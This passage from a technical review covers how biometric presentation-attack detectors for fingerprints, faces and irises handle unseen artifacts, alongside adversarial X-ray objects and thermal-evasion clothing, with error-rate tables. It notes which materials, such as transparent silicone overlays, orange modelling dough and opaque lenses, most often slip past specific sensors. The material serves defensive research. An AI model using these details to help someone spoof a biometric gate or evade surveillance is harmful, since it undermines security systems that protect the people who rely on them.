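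Repeated attempts help a biometric attacker, who needs to succeed only once before the system blocks further attempts, whereas a hidden sign has to stay hidden throughout. An artifact with a 10% chance of success on each of three independent attempts has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. A face or iris camera also works at a short and fairly constant distance, so an artifact doesn't have to work over 50 metres. The low success rate on cars therefore doesn't guarantee that biometric attacks will fail, but it is a reason not to assume that a result on a research detector, such as those in the two face experiments, will carry over to a commercial product.

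### Metal objects in X-ray images

An X-ray scanner records how much radiation passes through a bag, so changing an object's thickness or shape changes the image. Surface colour has no effect, much as visible colour need not affect a near-infrared iris image. *X-Adv* (2023) tested whether specially shaped metal objects in a bag could stop a detector from finding prohibited items.

The researchers made 16 such objects and collected 80 images with a commercial scanner. They could not use the scanner's own detection software, so they ran the images through research detectors. The table gives the mean average precision of two of these detectors, which is higher when a detector finds more items and raises fewer false alarms.

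| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial objects | 91.35% | 95.35% |
| Simulated objects | 30.28% | 27.18% |
| Real objects, chosen position | 33.16% | 24.67% |
| Real objects, slightly moved or turned | 50.97% | 57.38% |
| Real objects, random position | 76.17% | 75.57% |

At their chosen position, the real objects reduced the detectors' performance about as much as the simulated ones did. Much of the effect depended on position, since moving the objects slightly restored some of the lost performance and placing them randomly restored almost three-quarters of it.

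In a separate digital test on other images, DOAM's precision fell from 74.02% to 67.79% with unoptimised control objects and to 23.05% with optimised ones. Most of the larger drop therefore came from the optimisation rather than from the presence of an unfamiliar object.

In X-ray screening, as in biometrics, the objects change how much radiation reaches the sensor. But a passenger can't control how a bag's contents lie in the scanner, while someone presenting an artifact to a camera can adjust its position. Dependence on position may therefore be less of an obstacle in biometrics, at least at an unsupervised device.

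The errors also differ. A baggage detector misses a prohibited item if it finds no evidence of it, whatever else the image shows. A two-class presentation-attack detector can fail in a similar way if it accepts anything that lacks the signs of a known attack. A one-class detector is less comparable because it accepts only presentations that resemble those of living people.

### Clothing and thermal cameras

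Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. How much a surface emits depends on its temperature and its emissivity, which is the ratio of its emission to that of a perfect emitter at the same temperature. For an opaque material, the emissivity at a given wavelength equals one minus its reflectance. A coating that lowers emissivity from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore raises reflectance from 0.1 to 0.5, which changes the surface's optical properties even if its temperature stays the same.

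*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports a test of clothing with an optimised arrangement of insulating patches, which look black to a thermal camera. The attack success rate against YOLOv9, a widely used object detector, was 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors. Clothing designed using several networks together also worked against some detectors that the researchers treated as unknown.

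Ordinary thick clothing also changes a thermal image, so trials of optimised clothing need controls. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes a physical trial that compared optimised clothing with ordinary clothing, clothing with a random pattern and an earlier type of adversarial patch. The detectors used both visible-light and thermal cameras, so the clothing had to mislead them in both kinds of image.

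The researchers filmed 116 videos of groups of two to four volunteers and extracted one pair of images per second, for a total of 5,220 pairs. They report that the optimised clothing evaded several detectors across different scenes, angles and distances. The number of independent trials is closer to 116 than to 5,220, because each video supplied an average of 45 pairs showing the same people.

Earlier thermal patches worked mainly by blocking heat or changing the local temperature. *AdvDyn* (2026) notes that the resulting patterns have blurred edges and drift over time, and presents a patch that changes emissivity instead. Its 24 cells, in a six-by-four grid, can change emissivity electrically, so the pattern can change with the surroundings. The patch resembles the vanadium dioxide films more than a printed pattern does, because both use materials with switchable infrared properties. Unlike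 the films, it displays patterns that its designers optimised against a detector.

These results support the general point that optimised changes in infrared properties can mislead a classifier outside a simulation. They are less useful for estimating error rates in biometrics, because thermal cameras record radiation that a body emits, at much longer wavelengths than the reflected near-infrared light an iris camera uses. The detectors also had to find a person in a scene, whereas a presentation-attack detector decides whether a face or an eye is real.

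A detector's failure to find a person can help someone who wants to avoid recognition by a surveillance camera, but it doesn't help an impostor at a biometric gate. The gate stays closed if the system finds no face or eye to match.

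## Sensors that measure more wavelengths or depth

An artifact needs to resemble living tissue only in the light that the sensor records. If the sensor also records other wavelengths or the shape of the surface, an optical change that works in one image may not work in another. In the largest fingerprint test of this idea, detectors using short-wave infrared light (about 1,000–2,500 nm) caught every unfamiliar opaque overlay, but missed about a third of transparent silicone overlays and more than half of the fingers made of modelling dough.

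### Living skin in short-wave infrared

Skin's visible colour comes mainly from melanin and haemoglobin, according to *The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSA)*. Melanin varies greatly between people, so a detector working in visible light has to accept a wide range of colours as genuine.

Water absorbs more light in short-wave infrared than at shorter wavelengths. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) reports that this absorption peaks near 1,430 nm. Living skin contains water, so it looks darker at 1,450 nm than at 940 nm, but a paper mask does not. Kolberg, Gomez-Barrero and Busch (2020), in *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Methods*, report that skin of every tone reflects these wavelengths in the same way. Because there is less variation between people, a detector can be stricter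 without rejecting more genuine users.

The table uses invented brightness values to show how a second band separates two surfaces that match in the first. The last column is a measure that Tolosana, Gomez-Barrero and colleagues (2019) used in *Biometric Presentation Attack Detection: Beyond the Visible Spectrum*:

d = (i_a − i_b) / (i_a + i_b)

Here i_a and i_b are the brightness of the same pixel in two bands.

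| Surface | Brightness at 940 nm | Brightness at 1,450 nm | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living skin | 50 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Paper mask | 50 | 45 | 0.05 |
| Living skin in half the light | 25 | 5 | 0.67 |

Halving the light leaves d unchanged. Darkening the mask equally in both bands would also leave its d at 0.05 and so would not help an attacker. Only a change that affects the two bands differently could bring the mask's d closer to that of skin.

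Tolosana and colleagues photographed fingers at 1,200, 1,300, 1,450 and 1,550 nm and computed d for all six pairs of bands. A classifier then labelled each pixel as skin or not, and the share of non-skin pixels was the finger's score. This method had a D-EER of 12.61%, compared with 1.35% to 2.25% for three neural networks that received whole images made from the same four bands. The spectrum of each pixel was therefore useful, but the networks probably did better by also using patterns across the finger.

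### Two fingerprint studies

Tolosana and colleagues used 4,733 samples, including 35 types of artifact. They withheld five types from training, but had only 30 test images of them. At the D-EER threshold, two networks missed one image each and the third missed none. Even for zero misses in 30, the exact 95% interval for the true APCER extends to 12%.

The missed image showed a finger made of yellow modelling dough. The networks had trained on dough in other colours, because the researchers withheld only one type from each family of materials. This is close to testing a familiar material with a new pigment, which the conventional fingerprint studies did not do. However, there were only three images of yellow dough. The method based on individual pixels missed all three.

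Kolberg and colleagues tested far more artifacts, collecting 19,711 bona fide samples and 4,339 attack samples of 45 types. Their device recorded the same four bands with a sharper camera. It also shone a 1,310 nm laser on the finger and took 100 frames in one second. Laser light scatters differently in skin than in artificial materials, and the scattered pattern from skin changes slightly as blood moves.

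They withheld whole groups of artifacts from training, some defined by appearance and others by material. They also combined the scores of one laser network and one four-band network, with fixed weights:

s = 0.16 × s_laser + 0.84 × s_four-band

The table gives APCERs at a BPCER of 0.2%, calculated from the published counts of missed attacks. For the laser and the four bands, it gives the APCER of whichever detector did best in each test.

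| Withheld group | Attack images | Best laser detector | Best four-band detector | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fake fingers | 1,265 | 5.5% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| All overlays | 3,074 | 10.8% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Opaque overlays | 2,184 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Semi-transparent overlays | 377 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Transparent overlays | 513 | 14.4% | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| Silicone | 1,141 | 5.7% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
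| Dragon Skin and Ecoflex | 1,997 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gelatin, glue, latex, prints and wax | 860 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3D prints, dental material, dough and putty | 327 | 7.0% | 15.0% | 20.2% |

The four-band detectors did better than the single-wavelength laser detectors in eight of the nine tests. This supports measuring more wavelengths, although the laser also lit the finger less evenly than the lamps did.

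Transparent silicone was hard to detect because some of the recorded light came from the living skin underneath. The laser has the same problem, since it can record blood moving behind the overlay. When Kolberg and colleagues withheld all silicone from training, the combined detector missed 39 of the 157 transparent silicone overlays (25%) but none of the 912 opaque and semi-transparent ones. Transparency is the most obvious difference between these groups, but thickness and the exact type of silicone may have differed too.

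The combined detector failed on dough for a different reason. Orange dough reflects all four wavelengths almost exactly as living skin does. When dough was absent from training, the detector missed 66 of the 116 dough images. In the test on complete fake fingers, the four-band networks had serious trouble only with orange dough. They caught dough in other colours, so water alone cannot explain why orange dough matches skin.

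The match is imperfect, however. When the training data included every type, the combined detector missed only 26 complete fake fingers across all materials, in a test on 2,990 of the 4,339 attack images. The sensor had therefore recorded a difference that the detector could learn from examples.

The combined detector also made poor use of its second measurement. Its laser network missed only eight dough images when tested alone, but the detector gave that network's score a weight of 0.16. Rejecting any finger that either network flagged would have reduced the misses to eight or fewer, though it would also have rejected more genuine users.

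Across the four tests by material, the combined detector missed 109 of 4,325 attacks, or 2.5%. Chugh and Jain's conventional detector had an APCER of 24.8% on withheld materials at the same BPCER. The sensor may account for much of this gap, but the artifacts, networks and training sets also differed. Only a comparison on the same artifacts could show how much the extra bands contributed.

### Five near-infrared bands for the iris

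An iris camera can measure more wavelengths without using short-wave infrared. *SpectraIrisPAD* (Ramachandra and Venkatesh, 2025) used lamps at 800, 830, 850, 870 and 980 nm. The camera photographed each eye in all five bands within about three seconds, from 10–15 cm away. They collected 18,848 images, including 3,535 bona fide images of 40 irises. The attacks were six coloured contact lenses, irises shown on a Kindle and paper prints.

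Their detector uses DINOv2, one of the general image models that Anand and colleagues tested on single-band iris images. It has a separately trained final layer and classifier for each band, and each classifier estimates the probability of an attack. The final probability is a weighted average:

P = Σ w_k P_k / Σ w_k

P_k is the estimate for band k, and w_k depends on how accurate that band's classifier was on separate development images. If a band's image is unusable, the detector averages the estimates from the other bands.

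Ramachandra and Venkatesh trained the detector on one attack type at a time and tested it on the other seven, which is harder than a leave-one-out test. The table gives averages over the seven unseen types, with APCER and BPCER computed at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Attack type used for training | D-EER | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant Blue lens | 14.13% | 36.99% | 0.16% |
| Gemstone Green lens | 15.14% | 21.44% | 4.89% |
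| Sterling Gray lens | 5.61% | 25.46% | 0.00% |
| Pure Hazel lens | 12.25% | 17.25% | 3.58% |
| True Sapphire lens | 5.51% | 24.87% | 0.16% |
| Honey lens | 6.23% | 8.88% | 4.56% |
| Kindle display | 4.45% | 32.02% | 0.49% |
| Paper print | 4.31% | 19.32% | 0.16% |

The mean D-EER is 8.5%, but the mean APCER is 23.3%. For example, the detector trained on Kindle displays missed almost a third of the other attacks, even though a threshold set on the test data would have given an error rate of 4.45%.

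These results do not show how much the extra bands helped. Ramachandra and Venkatesh gave the older detectors in their comparison the same five bands and averaged their scores in the same way. D-NetPAD, one of the two detectors that the vanadium dioxide films had misled, still had a mean D-EER of 33.7%. The new detector's advantage over D-NetPAD therefore came from its network and training. Separate tests with fewer bands used different sets of valid images, so they do not isolate the effect of the extra bands either.

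The detector also doesn't compare brightness between bands. Each classifier receives a single band, and averaging their outputs cannot replace that comparison. Suppose two bands always give nearly equal brightness for a living iris, anywhere from 30 to 50. An artifact with a brightness of 30 in one band and 50 in the other looks normal in each band, and only comparing the two reveals it. An earlier method that Ramachandra and Venkatesh describe used reflectance at two wavelengths, 750 and 850 nm, at the border between the iris and the white of the eye. It worked on prints and textured lenses but depended on finding that border accurately.

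The bona fide test images also came from only 12 irises, and the test images for each lens came from only two wearers. The six lenses appear to belong to one product range, so training on one and testing on the others may change little more than the colour. Error rates differed widely from the average for some attack types, but the size of these differences is uncertain. For the detector trained on the blue lens, the paper gives the standard deviation of the D-EER as 8.69 points in one place and 14.69 in another.

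### Shape from two lamps

Photometric stereo estimates the shape of a surface from photographs taken under lamps in different positions. Fang, Czajka and Bowyer (2020), in *Robust Iris Presentation Attack Detection Fusing 2D and 3D Information*, applied it to textured contact lenses, using two near-infrared images of each eye. For a matt surface, the brightness values satisfy

I = c L n

The vector I contains a point's brightness under each lamp, the matrix L contains the directions of the lamps, c is the point's reflectance, and n is the direction the surface faces there. The software estimates the product c n and scales it to a length of one, which removes c. A uniform change in reflectance therefore does not affect the estimated shape.

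A bare iris is fairly flat, so the estimated directions are similar all over it. The opaque print on a textured lens casts shadows on the iris, and these move when the other lamp is on. The differences make the software estimate an uneven surface. The detector's score is the variance of the distance between each estimated direction and the average direction.

Fang and colleagues tested whether this shape-based method was less sensitive to new lens designs than a texture-based detector. They trained both on lenses from two brands and tested them on lenses of the same brands collected seven years later. The texture detector missed 51.91% of the newer lenses, with a BPCER of 0%, and the shape detector missed 31.64%, with a BPCER of 3.08%. When the training and test lenses came from the same recent collection, the texture detector missed 0.92% and the shape detector 7.36%. At least one manufacturer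 had visibly redesigned its lenses in the meantime, presumably for reasons unrelated to biometrics.

With a threshold set on older data, the shape detector caught 98.97% of Bausch & Lomb lenses but only 80.21% of Ciba Vision and 60.16% of Johnson & Johnson lenses. Fang and colleagues attribute the misses to the greater opacity of the last two brands. If a pattern hides almost all of the iris, little shadow is visible, so the surface appears flat. Lenses from these two brands also covered more of the iris and had less distinct inner edges, so opacity was not the only difference.

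Combining the texture and shape detectors caught more lenses than using either alone. On a camera model absent from training, the texture detector missed 40.19% of lenses and the shape detector missed 34.33%. Rejecting an eye if either detector flagged it reduced the miss rate (APCER) to 11.84%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 13.8% of lenses (0.4019 × 0.3433), so the two detectors mostly missed different images. The combined BPCER was 5.92%, the sum of their separate rates of 0.95% and 4.97%.

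### Depth and controlled light

Optical coherence tomography measures the light that returns from different depths below a surface. It could in principle show a transparent overlay and the finger beneath it as separate layers, which would address the hardest case for Kolberg and colleagues. Evidence for this is very limited. Tolosana and colleagues describe a 2011 study that combined tomography with nine wavelengths from 400 to 850 nm, but one volunteer supplied all the samples.

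Controlled illumination can also make an artifact's response harder to prepare in advance. *Face Flashing* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) used a screen to flash random colours at a face and recorded the reflected light. A face reflects each colour immediately, but an attacker replaying a video needs time to detect the colour, compute a response and display it. The system checks for this delay and whether the reflections fit the shape of a face. Its accuracy was 98.8% overall and 97.3% in the worst conditions tested.

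The timing check helps against computed video but not against a physical mask, which reflects the flashes as quickly as a face does. A mask with the right shape would also be more likely than a flat picture to pass the second check. Tang and colleagues excluded disguised faces from the scope of their work.

Recent face detectors combine colour images with infrared and depth. A depth camera measures the distance to each point, so it can distinguish a flat print from a face whatever the print's colour. *FMA-Net* (2026) tested a new detector on nine withheld attack types and reports a mean error, the average of APCER and BPCER, of 3.15%. Three versions of a standard network using only colour images had mean errors of 5.16% to 8.93%. The new detector also has a different network design, which may account for part of the improvement.

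Colour alone was enough to detect some of the withheld types. All three standard networks had errors below 0.6% on transparent masks, and *FMA-Net* reports 0% for the new detector. Attacks involving eyewear were harder to detect. They change only a small part of the face and can look like ordinary glasses, so the detector has to rely on reflections and edges around the lenses.

### Cost, new cameras and matching materials

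Sensors that measure more wavelengths or depth usually need more equipment and time. Short-wave infrared sensors, which Kolberg and colleagues used, generally cost far more than ordinary camera sensors. Their prototype had two cameras and took two to four seconds per finger. Photometric stereo is cheaper to add to an iris system because many commercial iris cameras already have lamps at two angles.

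A detector can still fail when the camera changes, much as some iris detectors failed when they were switched from near-infrared to visible light. In one test by Fang and colleagues, the shape detector missed 3.89% of lenses and rejected 26.71% of bona fide presentations on the camera model used to set its threshold. On another model, the scores shifted enough to make the same threshold lenient, and the detector missed 34.33% of lenses and rejected 4.97% of bona fide presentations.

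A detector that combines several kinds of image must also handle disagreements between them. *PA-FAS* (2025) notes that this makes learning considerably harder. *MMDG-Bench* (2026) measures how well such detectors transfer by training them on two collections of colour, depth and infrared images and testing them on a third.

Adding bands makes an accidental match less likely, but by less than it would if the bands were independent. If a material had a 20% chance of matching living tissue in each of four independent bands, its chance of matching in all four would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. However, reflectance usually changes gradually with wavelength, so a material that matches at 830 nm will probably also match at 850 nm. Four of the five bands in *SpectraIrisPAD* lie within 70 nm of each other. The four fingerprint bands span 350 nm and include the region where water absorbs strongly, but orange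 dough still came close to matching skin in all of them.

An attacker might also look for such a match deliberately. Kolberg and colleagues used artifacts selected by the project's sponsor, and Ramachandra and Venkatesh used commercial lenses, prints and a Kindle. Neither study altered an artifact in response to what the sensor measured, so their error rates may underestimate how often an attacker who does this would succeed. Tolosana and colleagues expected new defences to lead to new artifacts and planned to combine their surface images with measurements from below the skin. The clothing that evaded visible-light and thermal detectors at the same time is a reason to take deliberate matching seriously, although those detectors were designed to find people rather than artifacts.

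## Training methods meant to catch unseen artifacts

Developers can change how a detector is trained without replacing its sensors. Several training methods help detectors catch more unseen attacks than ordinary training does, but the detectors often reject more genuine users or improve on only some attack types. None of the tests below used artifacts that differed from known ones only in how they reflect, absorb or transmit light.

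### One-class detection with Diff-IrisPAD

A two-class detector learns from both bona fide presentations and attacks, while a one-class detector learns only from bona fide presentations. In principle, a one-class detector therefore doesn't depend on which artifacts its developer has collected. In *Diff-IrisPAD*, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a one-class detector on 28,056 bona fide iris images. They expected that a network able to restore genuine irises would do badly at restoring anything else.

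1. Software finds the iris, crops the image to it and resizes the crop to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. It damages a copy of the crop by adding noise, blurring it and lowering its resolution.
3. During training, a network learns how damaged and clean versions of genuine irises are related, so that it can restore the clean one.
4. In use, the software damages each new image in the same way and the network restores it. A second network measures how far the result differs from the original, which gives the score S.
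5. The detector rejects the presentation if S is above a threshold.

For step 3, the network learns to make the change gradually. It trains on noisy mixtures of the two versions, whose average is

(1 − m) · damaged + m · clean

where m runs from 0 to 1. If a pixel has the value 40 in the damaged crop and 60 in the clean one, its average at m = 0.5 is 50. The network predicts the increments along this path, and the training objective is the average absolute error of its predictions. To save computation, it works on a compressed version of the image.

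Sharma and colleagues set the threshold without using any attacks. They scored another 5,276 bona fide images and set the threshold at 0.164, the value that 90% of the scores fell below. On 12,926 new bona fide images, the detector had a BPCER of 11.19%. At that rate, a gate with 10,000 genuine users a day would turn away about 1,119 of them, compared with 20 at a BPCER of 0.2%.

They also ran leave-one-out tests of several two-class detectors on the same collection. The table gives the APCER for each attack type. The BPCER was 0.5% to 2.1% for ResNet50 and 0.9% to 3.3% for DINOv2.

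| Attack type, as the paper names it | Diff-IrisPAD | ResNet50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 0.98% | 77.6% | 72.0% |
| Fake with add-on | 2.83% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Post-mortem | 4.45% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Electronic display | 39.48% | 31.9% | 10.0% |
| Print and electronic display | 39.64% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Printed | 46.67% | 18.4% | 17.4% |
| Contact lens | 82.33% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Generated | 82.73% | 45.8% | 59.9% |

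Diff-IrisPAD missed 49.84% of all attacks. It was far better than the two-class detectors on the "artifact" and post-mortem classes and worse on prints and displays. Its advantage on contact lenses comes mostly from its threshold. It missed 82.33% of the lenses, while rejecting 11.19% of all images at random would miss 88.81%. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same BPCER, but the detectors in the published table have different BPCERs.

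The two-class detectors had an advantage of their own on the mixed class of prints and displays. When the researchers withheld that class from training, separate classes of prints and displays apparently remained, so the attack was hardly new to the detectors.

A detector trained only on genuine images can still miss most attacks of some types. An earlier one-class method, AnoDDPM, missed 98.17% of the "artifact" class at a BPCER of 9.21%. Its D-EER on displays was 75.27%, worse than guessing, so it tended to restore these attacks more accurately than living eyes. Restoration error measures how hard an image is to restore, and a smooth or blurred artifact may be easy to restore.

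Evidence from faces is also mixed. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection with Face RGB Images* (2018), the VIMAL research group's summary of its own experiments, compares one-class and two-class detectors on unseen attack types. Two-class detectors did better when the lighting matched the training data, and one-class detectors did better when it differed. The lighting changed for genuine faces as well as attacks, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of changing only the artifact.

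Sharma and colleagues did not test an artifact before and after an optical change. The closest class they tested was fakes with add-ons, because an added layer can change how light reaches the fake eye, as the vanadium dioxide films did. Diff-IrisPAD missed three of these 106 images. But DINOv2 missed none, so the class isn't especially hard, and nobody measured the layers' optical properties. The method might also miss a different optical change. If an artifact is uniformly darker, for instance, the network may copy the darkness into its restored image, leaving little difference between the input and restored images.

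### The cost of a strict threshold

A one-class detector can catch more attacks at a lower threshold, but genuine users with unusual eyes are then among the first it rejects. Suppose 950 of 1,000 genuine users have ordinary eyes, with an average score of 0.10. The other 50 have eyes that look different because of disease or surgery, with an average of 0.18. Lens attacks average 0.12. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04.

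| Threshold | Ordinary eyes rejected | Unusual eyes rejected | BPCER, all users | Lens attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 2.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.164 | 5.5% | 65.5% | 8.5% | 86.4% |
| 0.120 | 30.9% | 93.3% | 34.0% | 50.0% |

At the middle threshold, the BPCER is 8.5% overall but 65.5% for people with unusual eyes. Many of them would probably be rejected on every visit, because the cause is a lasting feature of the eye. Catching even half of the lens attacks would mean rejecting a third of all users.

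Adding more unusual eyes to the training data would lower the scores of such eyes, but it would also widen the range of images that the detector accepts, which may then include some artifacts. Sharma and colleagues report a single BPCER for all genuine eyes, so their results don't show whose eyes made up the rejected 11.19%.

### Synthetic attack images

Another approach keeps two-class training and adds synthetic examples of materials that the developer doesn't have. In *Fingerprint Spoof Generalization*, Chugh and Jain combined the ridge pattern from an image of one known material with the look of another. They then trained Fingerprint Spoof Buster on both real and synthetic images.

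The combination takes place in a network's internal features. If x stands for the features of the first image and y for those of the second, the transferred features are

t = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here μ is the mean of a feature across the image and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose a feature has the values 2, 4 and 6 at three points in a silicone print, and the same feature in a latex print has a mean of 10 and twice the standard deviation. The formula turns the silicone values into 6, 10 and 14. Their order stays the same, which helps preserve the ridges, but their mean and standard deviation now match those of the latex print. Chugh and Jain then averaged the original and transferred values, giving 4, 7 and 10, and a decoder network converted the result into an image.

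They repeated their leave-one-out test on 12 materials, each time using only the other 11 to make synthetic attacks. The average TDR on the withheld material rose from 75.24% to 91.78% at an FDR of 0.2%, so the APCER fell by two-thirds without more false rejections. Detection of silicone improved from 67.62% to 98.64%, but Play-Doh reached only 72.36% and printed paper 80.22%. The synthetic images made almost no difference for Gold Fingers, which went from 88.22% to 88.59%.

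Chugh and Jain also added synthetic images of living fingers, so that the detector couldn't learn to treat traces of the image generator as signs of an attack. They report results only for both additions together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The improvement was smaller on the 2017 fingerprint competition data, where the average TDR on new materials rose from 73.32% to 80.74% at an FDR of 1%.

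The closest Chugh and Jain came to testing an altered artifact was the mixture of silicone and latex body paint. Their original detector caught 20 of 24 images of the mixture, and it caught 23 after they fine-tuned it on 5,000 synthetic patches that combined the two materials. Three images are little evidence, and Chugh and Jain knew which materials to combine, whereas a developer facing an unknown artifact would not. The mixture also differed from the pure materials in more than its optical properties.

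Changing the level and contrast of image features is a little like simulating a change in a material's optics. However, averaging can only produce appearances between known ones. In the example above, a material whose feature values average 14 would fall outside the range from 4 to 10. A pigment or coating could have this effect, and the developer would need a real sample or an optical model to include it in training.

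### Scoring patches

Patch-based detectors such as Fingerprint Spoof Buster learn to label small parts of an image separately and base their decision on the average score. In *Fingerprint Spoof Detection*, this approach caught more attacks made with materials withheld from training than a whole-image network did.

Averaging works less well if only part of an artifact looks suspicious. Suppose a print has 48 patches, of which eight score 0.95 and 40 score 0.10. The average is 0.24, so a detector with a threshold of 0.4 accepts the print. Rejecting any print with a single suspicious patch would catch it but would also multiply false alarms. If each patch of a living finger had an independent 0.1% chance of raising one, the BPCER would be

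1 − 0.999⁴⁸ = 4.7%

Face researchers often supply a separate training target for each part of the image. *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, a survey chapter by Yu, Zhao and Lei (2022), describes several kinds. The simplest labels every patch of an attack image as fake. With others, the network learns to predict a map of the face's depth or of the light it reflects. For reflection, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted map and a target map, averaged over every pixel and colour channel. The final score can then use these maps as well as a single label.

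Reflection maps add optical information directly to training. The BCN network, which is trained on reflection maps, depth maps and patch labels together, had an APCER of 2.6% and a BPCER of 0.8% on unseen attacks in the OULU-NPU face collection. DeepPixBiS, which uses only patch labels, had an APCER of 11.4% and a BPCER of 0.6%. But all attacks in that collection are flat prints or phone replays, so the unseen attacks resemble the training attacks. When researchers trained BCN on one older collection and tested it on another, its half total error rate was 36.4%.

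The survey's tests vary attack devices, cameras and lighting, but none varies only an artifact's reflectance. The target maps also come from software and can be wrong. Yu and his co-authors note that for an attack with printed glasses, only the eye region should count as fake, but the usual label covers the whole face.

Although smaller patches can help, the iris network ZACH-ViT did worse on unknown contact lenses when Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero reduced its patch size.

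### Domain generalisation

Yusuf and colleagues point out that a feature that separates attacks from genuine faces in one collection may reflect how the images were recorded as much as the attacks themselves. Domain generalisation is meant to remove such features. The developer trains a detector on several collections, each treated as a domain, and hopes that what works in all of them will work in a new one.

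One method meant to catch unseen artifacts trains a second network to guess from the detector's features which dataset an image came from. The detector learns to separate attacks from genuine faces while making that guess as hard as possible. Another method holds back one dataset in each round of training and adjusts the detector to do well on it too. In both cases, the finished detector takes an ordinary image and compares one score with a threshold.

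The survey by Yu, Zhao and Lei compares methods trained on three face collections and tested on a fourth. The table gives the methods' half total error rates.

| Method | Type of training | Tested on Replay-Attack | Tested on CASIA-MFSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDG | Domain generalisation | 22.19% | 24.50% |
| NAS-FAS | Ordinary | 11.63% | 15.21% |
| SSDG | Domain generalisation | 11.71% | 10.44% |
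| SSAN | Domain generalisation | 8.88% | 10.00% |

Domain generalisation gave the best results, but the earliest version covered here did worse than a well-designed network with ordinary training. More recent error rates are much lower. *CPG-PAD* (2026) reports an average error rate of 2.46% after training on only two collections, compared with 23.89% for a version of SSDG.

The test collections contain the same broad attack types as the training collections, printed photographs and screen replays, so these results mainly show how well a detector copes with new cameras, people and lighting. According to the survey, "domain shift" in this field usually refers to conditions unrelated to the attack, and domain generalisation can make a detector somewhat less accurate under familiar conditions. The half total error rate combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many genuine users a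 method rejects.

Domain generalisation could make some optical changes harder to catch. Weaker light and a darker artifact darken the pixels in the same way, so a detector that has learned to ignore differences in brightness between collections may also ignore an artifact's unusual darkness. These studies did not test this by changing only an artifact's optics.

A related approach adapts the detector to a new camera using a few images from it. *Few-shot One-class Domain Adaptation Based on Frequency for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2022) used a small number of bona fide iris images and no attacks, and mixed their fine and coarse patterns with those of older images to make more training data. For fingerprints, Chugh and Jain used 100 live prints from a new reader to make synthetic images in its style. Their detector's average TDR rose from 21.25% to 43.23%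 at an FDR of 1%, so it still missed more than half of the attacks. Genuine images from a new camera show how that camera records people but contain no information about a new artifact.

### Training guided by where people look

*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) notes that networks trained in the ordinary way have trouble detecting unknown iris attacks, even when the attacks are obvious to a human viewer. Researchers have therefore tried to train networks to use the same parts of the image as people do.

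In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) used eye-movement recordings of experts and non-experts examining 765 near-infrared iris images. For each image, they combined the recordings into a heatmap of where people had looked. They also tried heatmaps of the first impression only, and removed glances that did not belong to any cluster.

During training, the network receives an iris image, its label and its heatmap. Leaving out the relative weight of the two terms, the objective is

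L = L_label + (1/N) Σ (M_i − H_i)²

L_label is the usual penalty for a wrong classification. M_i is the importance that the network gives to region i, H_i is the attention that people gave it, and N is the number of regions. If people gave two regions attention of 0.8 and 0.2, and the network gives them importance of 0.2 and 0.8, the second term is (0.36 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.36. The term is zero when M_i equals H_i in every region. After training, the detector needs only the iris image and compares its score with a threshold, as an ordinary detector does.

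The researchers trained DenseNet-121 with and without heatmaps. They withheld each of seven classes in turn and repeated every test 12 times. The table gives the share of each withheld class that the detector accepted at a BPCER of 1%, after ordinary training and after training with the best kind of heatmap. That kind used first impressions without stray glances.

| Withheld class | Ordinary training | With eye-movement heatmaps |
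|---|---|---|
| Paper prints | 55.40% | 19.23% |
| Prints of eyes with textured lenses | 23.37% | 39.37% |
| Textured contact lenses | 91.67% | 85.68% |
| Artificial eyes | 98.68% | 63.15% |
| Synthetic irises | 98.31% | 84.17% |
| Eyes photographed after death | 83.21% | 88.72% |
| Diseased eyes | 93.77% | 89.65% |
| Average | 77.77% | 67.14% |

For the four physical attacks at the top of the table, the average APCER fell from 67.3% to 51.9%. The detector caught many more prints and artificial eyes, but it still missed most artificial eyes and lenses. A comparable network tested on known attacks had an average APCER of 0.68% at the same BPCER.

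Dowling and colleagues found significant improvements on four of the seven classes and no significant losses, although error on printed lenses rose by 16 points. When they combined the classes statistically, the 95% interval for the best method ran from 42% to 93%, and the interval for ordinary training overlapped most of it. The average benefit for a new kind of attack is therefore quite uncertain.

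Hand-drawn heatmaps gave no improvement on average. The researchers suggest that deliberate marking misses subtle details that the viewer's eyes pick up. Some detectors using general-purpose image models did better on lenses or on eyes photographed after death, but worse on prints.

Diseased eyes belong to living patients, so accepting fewer of them means more false rejections, even though it looks like an improvement in the table. The detector rejected 6.2% of diseased eyes with ordinary training and 10.4% with the best heatmaps. A detector that used the general-purpose model SigLIP2 rejected 44.4%. All three had a nominal BPCER of 1%, but that rate was calculated without these patients.

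The tests did not include an artificial eye whose optical properties had changed while its shape and pattern stayed the same. Heatmaps could help if the change left visible edges or highlights, since people would probably look at those features. They would help less if the only difference were a slight change in brightness that people don't notice.

### Retraining on newly found artifacts

Once someone has found a new artifact, developers can add images of it to the training data. This often works well. DINOv3, for example, could detect one set of textured lenses only after its training included lenses from other collections.

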